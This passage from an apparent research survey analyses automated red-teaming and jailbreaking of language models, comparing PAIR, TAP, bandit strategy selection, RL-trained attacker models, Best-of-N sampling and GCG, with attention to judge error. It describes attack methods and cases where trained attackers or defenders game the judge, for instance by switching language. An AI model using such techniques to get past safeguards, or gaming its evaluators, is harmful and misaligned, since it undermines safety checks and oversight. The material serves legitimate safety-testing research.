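If a tester wants to find out whether a travel assistant invents flight times, a score of 0 shows only that an attempt failed. The assistant's answer may also show that it had no access to timetables, asked for a date first, or replied about trains, and each of these needs a different revision of the prompt. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and a ten-point score at most 3.3 bits. An answer of 150 tokens, the length used in both PAIR and TAP, can carry far more, and a language model can use some of it. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore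 doesn't apply to searches that use text feedback, just as it doesn't apply to those that use gradients.

There is little direct evidence that attacker models use this extra information well. When Chao and colleagues dropped the instruction to assess what to improve, the success rate against Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. But the same attacker had an 88% success rate against Vicuna in their main results, so a drop of this size may be variation between runs.

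### Adapting the choice of strategy

PAIR and TAP rely on the attacker model to come up with strategies as it writes the prompt. Some systems from 2025 and 2026 choose the strategy in a separate step. They treat this step as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose success rates are unknown at the start.

In *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025), the search chooses among ten attacker models, each trained by reinforcement learning to write in one style. One of its selection rules favours little-used models in the same way as Monte Carlo tree search. On HarmBench, with the benchmark's own classifier as judge, the version with this rule succeeded on 85.0% of requests to Llama-2-7B within 20 queries. The same comparison lists 7.5% for PAIR and 5.5% for TAP.

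Most of that gain probably did not come from the bandit. Ziakas and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-3.1-8B, allowing one attempt per request and counting any response without refusal keywords as a success:

| | Random choice of style | Bandit choice of style |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained attackers | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The test set was 104 requests, a fifth of AdvBench's 520, so the bandit's gain of 2.9 points for trained attackers amounts to three requests. Ziakas and colleagues also propose using the bandit's choices to diagnose a target's weaknesses, but their two selection rules gave different results for GPT-3.5. One rule chose a single style in 71% of attempts, while the other chose that style in 10% and chose another more often. Chance successes early on may explain the difference.

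*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) works with a much larger set of options. It combines 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet. Even one request with two tactics allows more than 8 trillion combinations. Before each trial, the method draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network predicts the success of each and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The method uses both to draw a random score for each combination, then passes the highest-scoring one to the attacker model.

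The network plays the same role as the surrogate model in Bayesian optimization, and it also needs a useful measure of distance between inputs. Zymet and colleagues got this measure from a model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. When they replaced it with a language model that lacked this training, the search learned more slowly and reached a lower success rate. Prior knowledge therefore helps with text partly by making the search space smoother, so that nearby inputs tend to produce similar results.

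Their baseline drew combinations at random from the same collection, so unlike the comparisons with PAIR and TAP it isolates the adaptive choice. Each version ran for 10,000 trials with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The network had a cautious setting, which explored more, and an aggressive one:

| Target model | Random combinations | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
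| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

These gains are large, but much of the aggressive setting's gain came from repeated successes on the same requests. On Llama-3-70B, it produced 4,500 successes from 1,052 different requests, compared with 876 successes from 864 requests for random choice. That is about five times as many successes, but only 22% more requests. The cautious setting produced fewer successes, 1,552, but they covered 1,321 requests, 53% more than random choice. The cautious setting is better for a tester who wants to know how many kinds of failure exist, even though its success rate is about a third of the aggressive setting's.

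Zymet and colleagues also report 93.4% on HarmBench for Llama-3-70B, against 24.4% for TAP and 21.5% for PAIR. They took the TAP and PAIR scores from another paper. Their own method had 10,000 training trials on the target and then up to 150 attempts per request. A method with an independent 1.8% chance of success on each attempt would reach 93.4% in 150 attempts. The comparison with random combinations is much better evidence.

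CART, from Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, chooses among twelve categories of risk, which include invented facts and needless refusals as well as harmful content. It uses Thompson sampling, as Awasthi and colleagues did in driving. For a category r with n_r tests and f_r failures so far, it draws

$$\theta_r \sim \mathrm{Beta}(f_r+1,\; n_r-f_r+1)$$

and tests the category with the highest draw. A category with six failures in ten tests draws 0.58 on average, and one with no failures in ten draws 0.08. An untested category can draw anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, so it beats the first of these 42% of the time. The attacker model must also vary the setting, role, language or format of each new prompt, which is a direct remedy for repetition.

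Zhang and colleagues compared CART with replaying stored benchmark prompts unchanged. On 760 harmful requests and tasks, CART found more failures in all seven target models, with a gain of 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2. CART both rewrites the prompts and adapts to the results, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. The same attacker model might have done nearly as well by rewriting prompts without feedback.

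In another experiment, more relevant to prior knowledge, they kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried every pairing of seven attacker models and seven judges. Averaged over the judges, GPT-5.5 found failures in 57.8% of its tests. The next best attacker, Grok 4.3, found them in 25.8%, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in 12.7%. The choice of attacker explained 73.9% of the variation between pairings, and the choice of judge explained 5.6%. They ran each pairing only once, but they used the same search procedure throughout, so differences this large must come mainly from what the attacker models can write.

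### Language models that seed driving searches

Driving testers can use the same knowledge and keep their numerical optimisers. Many testers use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most dangerous scenarios of each generation and alters or combines them to make the next. The first generation is usually random, and the search may waste many runs on harmless traffic or settle on one kind of collision.

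*An LLM-enhanced Multi-objective Evolutionary Search for Autonomous Driving Test Scenario Generation* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes LEADE, a genetic search in which a language model writes the starting scenarios. The language model first extracts the road, the weather and the movements of other road users from dashcam videos, and other software converts these into short scenario programs. The language model then writes the first generation from these programs and a statement of the test requirements. When the search gets stuck, the language model receives the characteristics of earlier generations and writes new starting scenarios that differ from them.

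Tian and colleagues tested LEADE on Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system in commercial use. In 14 hours, LEADE exposed ten types of safety violation, including four that two existing search methods without a language model did not find on the same roads. Those methods also differ from LEADE in other ways, so the seeds may not explain the whole gain. A fair test of the seeds would run LEADE's own genetic algorithm from a random first generation. Some of the benefit may also come from the videos, which supply realistic traffic whether or not a language model reads them.

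This division of labour makes sense given where surrogates struggle. Tian and colleagues warn that a language model alone produces unreasonable scenarios, because traffic has too many dimensions for it to represent accurately. But it can choose a junction, a truck and a pedestrian that plausibly belong together. The genetic algorithm can then vary the positions and speeds in the resulting program in the usual way, because they are numbers.

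### Blind spots and refusals

An attacker model that writes only fluent text can't find failures that only strange text triggers. Results from Mehrotra and colleagues seem to be a clear example. On Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests, TAP on 4% and PAIR on none.

This example is weaker than it looks. The GCG figure comes from an earlier version of Chao and colleagues' paper. The later version, which used different requests and Llama Guard as the judge, reports 2% for GCG and 4% for PAIR. Red-Bandit reached 85% on the same target with readable prompts, so fluent prompts that made Llama-2 fail existed, but the attacker models in PAIR and TAP did not find them. Their failure came more from how they usually write prompts than from a limit of fluent text. A stronger example is the malfunctioning tokens that *GlitchMiner* searches for, because an attacker model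 that writes ordinary sentences will rarely produce them.

Attacker models can also refuse the task. In PAIR, GPT-3.5 had a success rate of 69% as the attacker, compared with 78% for the much smaller Vicuna-13B and 88% for Mixtral. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because it had trouble keeping to the required output format. Yet GPT-5.5 was by far the best attacker in CART, where the task was to write tests for many kinds of failure. Refusal therefore depends on the model and on how the tester frames the task, and a tester can usually switch to another model.

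### Errors by the judge

Judge error is harder to avoid, because PAIR and TAP stop at the first response that the judge accepts. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 88% of the responses but accepted 16% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard accepted only 7% of the harmless responses but missed 47% of the harmful ones. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount successful attacks rather than overcount them.

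At a 7% error rate, the chance of at least one false success in 90 independent attempts would be 99.9%. But about 9,000 queries to Claude 2.1 produced no response that the judge accepted. The judge must be far more accurate on plain refusals than on the responses in the labelled set, so most of its errors are probably on partial and evasive answers. A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts will drift towards prompts that produce such answers.

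Using the same model to guide the search and judge the results can distort the size of the gap between two methods without changing which one ranks higher. With GPT-4 in both roles, TAP beat PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo by 40 percentage points. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the responses by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, TAP led by 18 points.

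## Training: attacker models taught by reinforcement learning

PAIR and TAP start every test goal from scratch because they don't change the attacker model's weights. If finding one failure takes 90 queries, the next goal may take another 90. Reinforcement learning updates the weights after each batch of trials, so the attacker learns from the trials and can then write prompts for new goals without searching. Casper and colleagues chose this method partly because a trained generator can produce as many new prompts as the tester wants with little additional work. Most of the work comes before the first useful prompt, so training is worthwhile only if the tester needs enough failures.

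### The objective and the update

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* and most later work use the same basic objective. In the notation of *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, training looks for the attacker π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[R(x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

R(x) is the judge's average score for the target model's responses to prompt x, and π_ref is the language model that training started from. The second term is the drift penalty, which is meant to keep the prompts close to natural language. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the attacker's prompts, and it grows as the attacker generates more prompts that the original model would rarely have written.

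The simplest way to train is to draw a prompt, run one trial and update the weights θ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\left(R(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}-b\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(x)$$

where η is the learning rate and b is the average score of recent prompts. A prompt that scores above average becomes more likely, and one that scores below average becomes less likely. The update needs no gradient from the target model, so black-box access is enough.

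The driving policies use nearly the same update rule, but their output is Gaussian, so when one disturbance succeeds, similar disturbances also become more likely. An attacker model outputs a separate probability for every token, and the update directly raises only the probability of the token the model sampled. Similar tokens become more likely only if the network already treats them alike, which it has learned to do from ordinary text.

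### Why training needs a fluent start

If every prompt in a batch fails, every score equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from the judge's scores. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) used 1,536 prompts from a fluent attacker in each update. At the start of training, about 4% of them succeeded, or roughly 64 per update. If an attacker that wrote random tokens succeeded once in a million prompts, more than 99.8% of updates of this size would contain no successes.

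An attacker that starts out fluent may still fail against a target trained to refuse harmful requests. In one comparison on two such targets, described below, an attacker trained with a novelty reward found no effective prompts. Testers can add rewards that don't depend on the target's failure. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to attack. It initially succeeded on at most 0.5% of requests, partly because it refused the task. They also scored its prompts and written reasoning, which gave it something to learn from before its attacks worked. After training, it succeeded on 71% to 79% of requests.

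### The first large experiment

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. It also used Gopher as the attacker, and a smaller classifier judged whether each reply was offensive.

Before training, 3.7% of the attacker's half a million questions drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on the successful questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, penalizing it for drifting from the fine-tuned model. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply. This reduced the average number of questions per offensive reply from 27 to less than 2.5, not counting training.

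However, 78% of those questions contained the same word, because the attacker kept repeating one pattern. A stronger penalty, which trades some success for variety, gave questions about as varied and effective as those from paid human testers.

### Why the attacker collapses

The objective itself favours collapse. The attacker that maximises it exactly would write each prompt with probability

$$\pi^*(x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

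For example, two prompts that the original model would write equally often might have average scores of 0.9 and 0.6. With β at 1, the ideal attacker writes the first 1.35 times as often as the second. The ratio is 20 with β at 0.1 and about 10 trillion with β at 0.01. Without a penalty, the attacker would write only the highest-scoring prompt, however small its lead.

Training can also collapse before it reaches this ideal. The attacker learns only from prompts it writes, so once it stops trying an approach, it gets no further evidence that the approach works. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), earlier attackers with a drift penalty often lost diversity and became deterministic.

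*PISmith* (2026) separates the drift penalty into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-H(\pi)+H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Minimising the first part raises the attacker's entropy H(π), a measure of how varied its outputs are. Minimising the second pulls the attacker towards the original model, which isn't specialised to the target's weaknesses. *PISmith* therefore drops the second part and keeps an entropy bonus. That should help the attacker explore, but staying close to the original model also keeps the prompts readable.

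### Rewards for variety

Casper and colleagues added a reward for larger distances between the target model's embeddings of the prompts in a batch. Without this reward, the attacker collapsed, but not onto a prompt that worked, so high reward alone can't explain every collapse.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* rewards the attacker for writing prompts that differ from earlier ones. But when novelty counts toward the score, an attacker can gain more from a new prompt than from an effective one.

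Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, use a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to draw each prompt in proportion to its reward instead of seeking the highest reward. Their reward and training loss are

$$G(x)=c(x)^{1/\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\kappa},\qquad
L(x)=\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi(x)}{G(x)}\right)^2$$

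Here c(x) is the toxicity classifier's probability of a toxic response, averaged on a logarithmic scale, and Z is a learned constant. The loss is zero when π(x) = G(x)/Z. The settings τ and κ control how strongly the attacker favours toxicity and fluency, respectively. Two equally fluent prompts with toxicity scores of 0.9 and 0.6 appear in the ratio 60 to 40 when τ is 1, but about 98 to 2 when τ is 0.1.

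A GFlowNet can therefore be as narrow as an attacker with a weak drift penalty. One practical advantage is that it can keep learning from an approach it has stopped using, because it draws about half of its training prompts from a store of earlier ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues then filter the prompts from this first stage for toxicity and fluency and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those that pass.

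Against Gemma-2b-it, the first stage alone succeeded 11.6% of the time, and the full method succeeded 85.2% of the time. The attacker with a novelty reward scored zero. Plain reinforcement learning scored 98.5%, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time. Against another target, Llama-2-7B, the full method took just under two days to train, while plain reinforcement learning took more than five.

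Most of the success on Gemma came from the second stage. Showing a language model five example prompts, without training it, gave a success rate of 18.3%, higher than the GFlowNet stage alone. A useful test would be to collect the successful prompts from this method and fine-tune on them. Lee, Kim and colleagues tried only one replacement for the GFlowNet, the novelty-trained attacker, which found no prompts worth keeping.

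### Generated goals and repeated attempts

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that relies less on the attacker for variety. A language model first generates thousands of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker receives one goal at a time and is also rewarded for keeping its prompt similar to an example written for that goal.

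In the multi-step version, the attacker makes five attempts at each goal during training. Each attempt after the first also earns a reward for differing from the earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goals, so that they measure differences in style instead of subject. They multiply the rewards, so a high score on one can't easily make up for a low score on another.

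The table gives their results for unsafe responses from GPT-4 Turbo. Diversity is the average embedding distance between prompts. The second column counts any response flagged by a general moderation classifier, and the third counts successes on the assigned goal.

| Attacker | Any unsafe response | Assigned goal | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example | 1% | – | 0.24 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
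| Novelty reward | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Generated goals, one step | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Generated goals, multi-step | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |
| Multi-step with style reward | 79% | 3% | 0.14 |

Beutel and colleagues clearly improved on plain reinforcement learning, but their trained attackers seldom achieved the assigned goals. The reward for success averaged the goal-specific score with the moderation score, and the attackers mostly learned to raise the moderation score. The results also varied widely. The standard deviation for the novelty reward was 42 percentage points across three runs.

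A second experiment used only goal-specific scores. The attacker tried to make the target follow instructions it had placed in web pages or tool outputs the target read. Multi-step training raised success from 2% to 42%, while diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. Generated goals preserved variety much better when the attacker had no general score to exploit.

### Training the attacker and defender together

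Bullwinkel and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes several prompts for the same goal, and GRPO compares them with one another. The advantage of prompt i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one prompt in a group of 16 succeeds, with success scored 1 and failure 0, its advantage is 3.9 and each of the others has −0.26. If all succeed or all fail, Bullwinkel and colleagues set every advantage to zero.

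They trained attackers against GPT-4.1, scoring both the target's response and the attacker's prompt. In conversations with several turns, the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message, and every turn gets its own reward. The table shows success rates on HarmBench for attackers based on Qwen2.5-14B, as scored by the benchmark's own classifier:

| Attack | Untrained | Refusals removed | Trained with GRPO |
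|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 33.0% | 25.5% | 79.5% |
| Up to five turns | 60.0% | 55.0% | 91.0% |

Removing the model's refusals did not make it a better attacker, so training did more than make it more willing to attack. The training requests came from another benchmark, AdvBench. The five-turn attacker also succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of HarmBench requests when attacking three models it had not trained against.

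In a second experiment, the attacker and a Qwen2.5-7B defender trained in turns, switching every ten steps. The attacker first trained alone, because otherwise the defender quickly dominated. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the success rate of attacks on the defender fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial requests. The defender also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 99.2% to 88.8%. These figures come from one training run per setting.

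The defender remained weaker against a collection of older attacks, which still succeeded 24.0% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that its training attacks were too narrow, because the attacker had come to use only a few framings for its requests. In a separate attacker-only test, they tried an entropy bonus inspired by *PISmith*. The average distance between prompts for the same goal rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but the attacker's success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. Another method kept entropy stable without changing either result much. Both methods act on individual tokens, so they can vary an attack's wording without changing the idea behind it.

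Tava repeated the alternating training with a different defender and measured how much variety the attacker's prompts lost. In each of three runs, the attacker wrote 36,864 training prompts over 24 updates. By the end, the average distance between prompts for the same request had fallen by 37% to 39%. The prompts had also become longer, which affects the distance measure, but among prompts of similar length the distance still fell by 28% to 32%. First-attempt success against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

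In two runs, variety rose to 41% and 66% above its starting level before it fell, so a tester who saves prompts throughout training may keep some that the final attacker would no longer write. Tava did not train an attacker against a fixed defender for comparison, so its results don't show whether training the attacker and defender together caused the loss of variety.

### ASTPrompter

Adaptive stress testing looks for likely paths to failure in driving and aviation. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies that method's reward to language models that have learned to continue text but have not been trained as chatbots. Each test starts with harmless text from Reddit. The attacker adds a passage, the target continues it, and they repeat this for three turns.

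For conversation s, attacker text x and target response y, the reward for one turn is

$$R=\alpha\,u(y)+\zeta\,u(x,y)+\gamma\,\frac{\log p_{\text{target}}(x\mid s)}{|x|}$$

The function u is the probability that a text is unsafe, according to the classifier Llama Guard 3. The first term scores the target's response alone, and the second scores it together with the attacker's text, since two harmless passages can become harmful when combined. The third term is the average log probability per token that the target gives to the attacker's text. The target provides these probabilities, whereas in driving the tester has to supply a model of which disturbances are likely.

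This reward is denser than the original because ASTPrompter scores unsafe text at every turn, while adaptive stress testing scores the miss distance only at the end of a run. ASTPrompter also divides by the length |x|, so longer text doesn't accumulate a larger penalty the way a longer run of disturbances would.

#### The paired tree

Training examples come from a tree of conversations:

1. Start with one harmless passage.
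2. Have the attacker write two alternative continuations.
3. Have the target respond to each.
4. Rank the two alternatives by their rewards.
5. Continue from both conversations in the same way.

The first turn produces one pair, the second two and the third four, for a total of seven pairs and fourteen target responses. Both texts in a pair follow the same conversation, so neither can score higher because of a better starting point.

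This tree has a different purpose from the one in Monte Carlo tree search. It expands both branches instead of concentrating on the more promising one. Training uses the pairs and then discards the tree, so only the attacker's weights retain what was learned from it. The ranking also uses only the reward for the current turn, so a harmless passage gets no credit for setting up a failure two turns later. Monte Carlo tree search would give it that credit through its averages.

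#### Why the solver changed

The solvers used for driving scenarios are poorly suited to text. Monte Carlo tree search learns by returning to the same branch, but a language model rarely writes the same passage twice. Progressive widening could force the search to reuse passages, but it would still have to try each one several times. The Gaussian policy is a poor fit because tokens have no meaningful average.

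An attacker language model solves both problems, and Hardy and colleagues train it with identity preference optimisation (IPO). For a preferred text x⁺ and a rejected text x⁻, IPO minimises

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(x^+\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^-\mid s)}{\pi(x^-\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+\mid s)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right]^2$$

The logarithm measures how far training has shifted the attacker's relative probabilities for the two texts from those of the original model. The loss pushes that shift towards a fixed target, 1/(2β). Because the target is finite, IPO limits drift from the original model, much as the drift penalty does.

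Hardy and colleagues chose IPO over the related method DPO because their reward combines several objectives, and IPO requires only knowing which item in each pair ranks higher. They collected new pairs from the current attacker in every round, so training kept up with changes in its behaviour and did not require an existing set of successful prompts.

Like CMA-ES, IPO ignores the size of the difference between rewards, so a pair with rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 counts as much as one with 0.9 and 0.1. A pair provides a training signal even when both responses are harmless, because one text is usually more likely than the other. That signal teaches the attacker to write likely text, but not necessarily text that causes failures. Hardy and colleagues did not compare IPO with policy gradients, so their results don't show which works better with this reward.

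#### Results on Llama-3.1 8B

The attacker and the target both started as copies of Llama-3.1 8B. The baselines were a copy fine-tuned on an existing collection of prompts, a copy with no further training, another trained attacker (AdvPrompter), and prompts written by people. Log perplexity is the average negative log probability per token, so lower values mean more likely text.

| Attacker | Unsafe responses | Responses per failure | Log perplexity |
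|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 2.6 | 3.67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.4% | 13.5 | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter | 5.7% | 17.5 | 4.42 |
| Human-written prompts | 3.0% | 33 | 4.28 |
| Untrained copy | 2.6% | 38 | 3.07 |

ASTPrompter's success rate is 5.3 times that of supervised fine-tuning, 6.8 times that of AdvPrompter, 13 times that of the human-written prompts and 15 times that of the untrained copy. The last ratio compares ASTPrompter with random sampling and doesn't count its 10,000 training steps. Hardy and colleagues also report that ASTPrompter's text is 2.1 times as likely as a baseline's. That figure matches the comparison with AdvPrompter. Supervised fine-tuning produced slightly more likely text than ASTPrompter did.

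These ratios are uncertain because they come from one training run, and Llama Guard 3 was used both to train the attacker and to judge the results. In a test of transfer between models, the same pairing of attacker and target had a mean unsafe score of 0.23, compared with 0.43 in the main experiment. Different reward weights may explain the gap, since the text in the transfer test was also more likely. The lower score is still about twice the 0.11 for supervised fine-tuning.

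The transfer test also raises the possibility that the attackers may have learned to write passages that almost any model would continue unsafely, more than to find weaknesses in one particular target. The choice of target made little difference to the mean unsafe score. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, the score was between 0.66 and 0.76 on all four targets, and with TinyLlama it was never above 0.07.

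### Learned judge errors

When PAIR stops at a response that the judge wrongly accepts, the tester gets one false failure, but a trained attacker can produce the same false failure thousands of times. Suppose a trick that fools the judge scores 0.9 on average and a real failure scores 0.8. If β is 0.05 and both are equally likely at the start, the ideal attacker would write the trick 7.4 times as often as the real failure.

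Casper and colleagues saw this risk in practice when a judge they had trained on existing claims, for comparison, rewarded nonsense. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to add a rule that gave attackers no prompt reward if they answered the harmful request themselves instead of asking the target. Another rule removed the reward from defenders that switched language to avoid the judge.

Testers can reduce the risk by using a different judge for the final results, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, or by having people check a sample. Neither method finds failures that the training judge missed, because the attacker never earned a reward for them. This problem is smaller for driving policies when failure means a collision.

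### When the target changes

A trained attacker can stop working when developers update the target model. The attacker that Lee, Kim and colleagues trained with plain reinforcement learning succeeded 98.5% of the time on Gemma-2b-it but never on a later version, Gemma-1.1-2b-it, because it had learned essentially one prompt, which no longer worked. Their full method produced an attacker with more varied prompts, and its success rate fell only from 85.2% to 77.2%.

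They also found a way to adapt the attacker to a new target with less computation than training again from the beginning. They ran the prompts stored from the first stage on the new target, kept those that worked, and repeated only the fine-tuning stage. The adapted attacker did better than the old one used unchanged. The fine-tuning took about two hours in their timing test, although scoring the stored prompts requires additional trials.

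When the attacker and defender are trained together, the attacker's target keeps changing. Near the end of Tava's runs, about 40% of training prompts succeeded against the current defender. At the last checkpoint, 58% to 81% of first attempts succeeded against the original defender. The two measurements used different requests, so the defender's training may account for only part of the gap.

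## Does guided search beat random search at equal compute?

Surrogate models, search trees, gradients and trained attackers all use computation that a tester could spend on more random trials. Random trials are also easier to run in parallel because none depends on another's result. A tester with a thousand machines can run a thousand trials at once, while each of GCG's 500 steps has to wait for the one before. Random search also has almost no settings to tune, and a misleading objective can't steer it because it doesn't use the objective to choose trials.

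Sceptics of guided search can add that many studies never properly test whether it beats random search. Several of the driving experiments described so far compared their method only with a grid or another guided method, or had no baseline.

### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) attacks language models by plain sampling. The method sends N random variations of a request to the target model and succeeds if the judge accepts any of the responses. It needs only black-box access and doesn't use the results of earlier trials to guide later ones.

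They also looked for patterns in which variations worked by asking models to describe separate lists of successful and unsuccessful variations. They found no significant relationship between the variations and the content of the requests. If there is no pattern, random sampling over these variations is as good as any guided search. However, asking a model to describe a list is a weak test, because it would miss a pattern that appears only in the token-forcing loss.

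The success rate rises with N roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in N cuts the shortfall from complete success by about the same factor. This is slower than it would be if all requests were equally hard. With the same chance p of success on every draw, the share of unbroken requests would be (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. But requests differ, and the easy ones break first. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses a formula from Feng and colleagues that assumes a beta distribution of success rates across requests:

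$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)=1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

B is the beta function, and α and β set how the rates are spread. For large N, the unbroken share shrinks as a power law, in proportion to N^(−α). If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally common (α = β = 1), the unbroken share is 1/(N + 1), or 10% after 9 draws and 1% after 99. If every request instead had a rate of 50%, only 0.2% would remain unbroken after 9 draws.

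The measured curves are less regular. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law, and suggests that a reported switch to faster growth at large N comes from the limited size of the datasets. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, many requests never succeeded in 100 draws, so the formula needed a separate group of requests with a success rate of zero. The rest split into a group that succeeded on nearly every draw and a long tail that rarely did.

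This split matters more than the exact curve when choosing a method. A request that succeeds on nearly every draw doesn't need guided search. A request that fails 100 times in a row may have a success rate of 2%, in which case more sampling will probably succeed soon, or a rate so low that more sampling is hopeless.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeatedly sending unchanged requests produced an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% when the language model Qwen3 judged the responses, and an informal manual review put it at 42%. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks, so a ranking at one number of attempts may not hold at another.

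### Thirty-three methods with the same budget

*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design new search algorithms, benchmarks 33 published methods, giving each the same amount of compute. Each method must find a 15-token input that makes the target model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The input contains no request or instruction and the output is meaningless, so information about what people usually write doesn't help.

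Each search may use up to 10^17 operations, counted with the usual estimate for forward and backward passes. For methods that don't compute gradients, only forward passes count toward this limit. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the limit allows about 286,000 forward passes over the 25 tokens, or about 555 GCG steps with 512 candidates each. The table gives the token-forcing loss for selected methods on targets not used to tune them.

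| Search method | Average | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best untuned method, a refinement of GCG | 3.23 | 3.41 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 4.38 | 4.05 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 1.78 | 5.04 | 7.62 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | 7.55 | 6.66 | 6.47 | 13.87 | 11.67 |
| Genetic algorithm | 10.51 | 8.66 | 8.43 | 9.97 | 14.76 | 10.76 |
| Random search | 12.33 | 9.82 | 9.62 | 12.74 | 17.45 | 12.03 |
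| Best-of-N, adapted | 15.73 | 13.59 | 12.42 | 16.63 | 20.62 | 15.39 |

The losses must be averages per token, because the total for ten random tokens would start near 100. A model that gave each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.4. Random search reached 9.82, which makes the target tokens less than twice as likely as they would be under that uniform model. GCG reached 4.15, which makes them about 500 times as likely.

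This is strong evidence that guidance helps when success is extremely rare and small improvements show up in the loss. But the benchmark measures progress in lowering the loss, not the number of failures found. Even at a loss of 4.15, each target token has a probability of only about 1.6%, so the model would almost never produce all ten.

#### What the benchmark removed

*Claudini* compares the methods purely as optimisers. It removes everything specific to getting past a model's refusals, including prompt templates, judges and special starting points, and requires every method to lower the loss on the whole target. The paper warns that a low rank in this comparison doesn't mean a method is weak in its original setting.

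In its original form, random search adds a suffix to a carefully designed prompt template, starts from tokens already chosen for the particular model, and tries to raise the probability of a single opening token. The benchmark removes all three advantages, which hurts random search more than the other methods. Much of the original method's success came from the template, which brought the model close enough to failure that small random changes could cause it.

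The benchmark's adapted Best-of-N differs substantially from the original, which draws its variations independently and uses a judge. The adapted version makes small changes to the current best input and keeps each one that lowers the loss. Because this search is guided, though not by gradients, its score of 15.73 doesn't measure how well independent sampling works.

A gradient doesn't help much if the objective is poor. REINFORCE-GCG, a variant of GCG, normally learns from a judge's scores, but in the benchmark its reward is the share of positions at which the model's output matches the target. A model almost never produces a particular random token by chance, so this reward is nearly always zero at the start. REINFORCE-GCG ended at 16.12 on Qwen-2.5-7B, worse than random search at 12.03.

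More randomness didn't help GCG either. The annealed version from Tan and colleagues, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, had an average loss of 9.95, more than twice that of ordinary GCG.

Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap between GCG and random search. A hundred rounds of automatic tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. The study tuned only the 25 best methods, which did not include random search. But random search would have needed an improvement nearly seven times as large as GCG's to match even untuned GCG.

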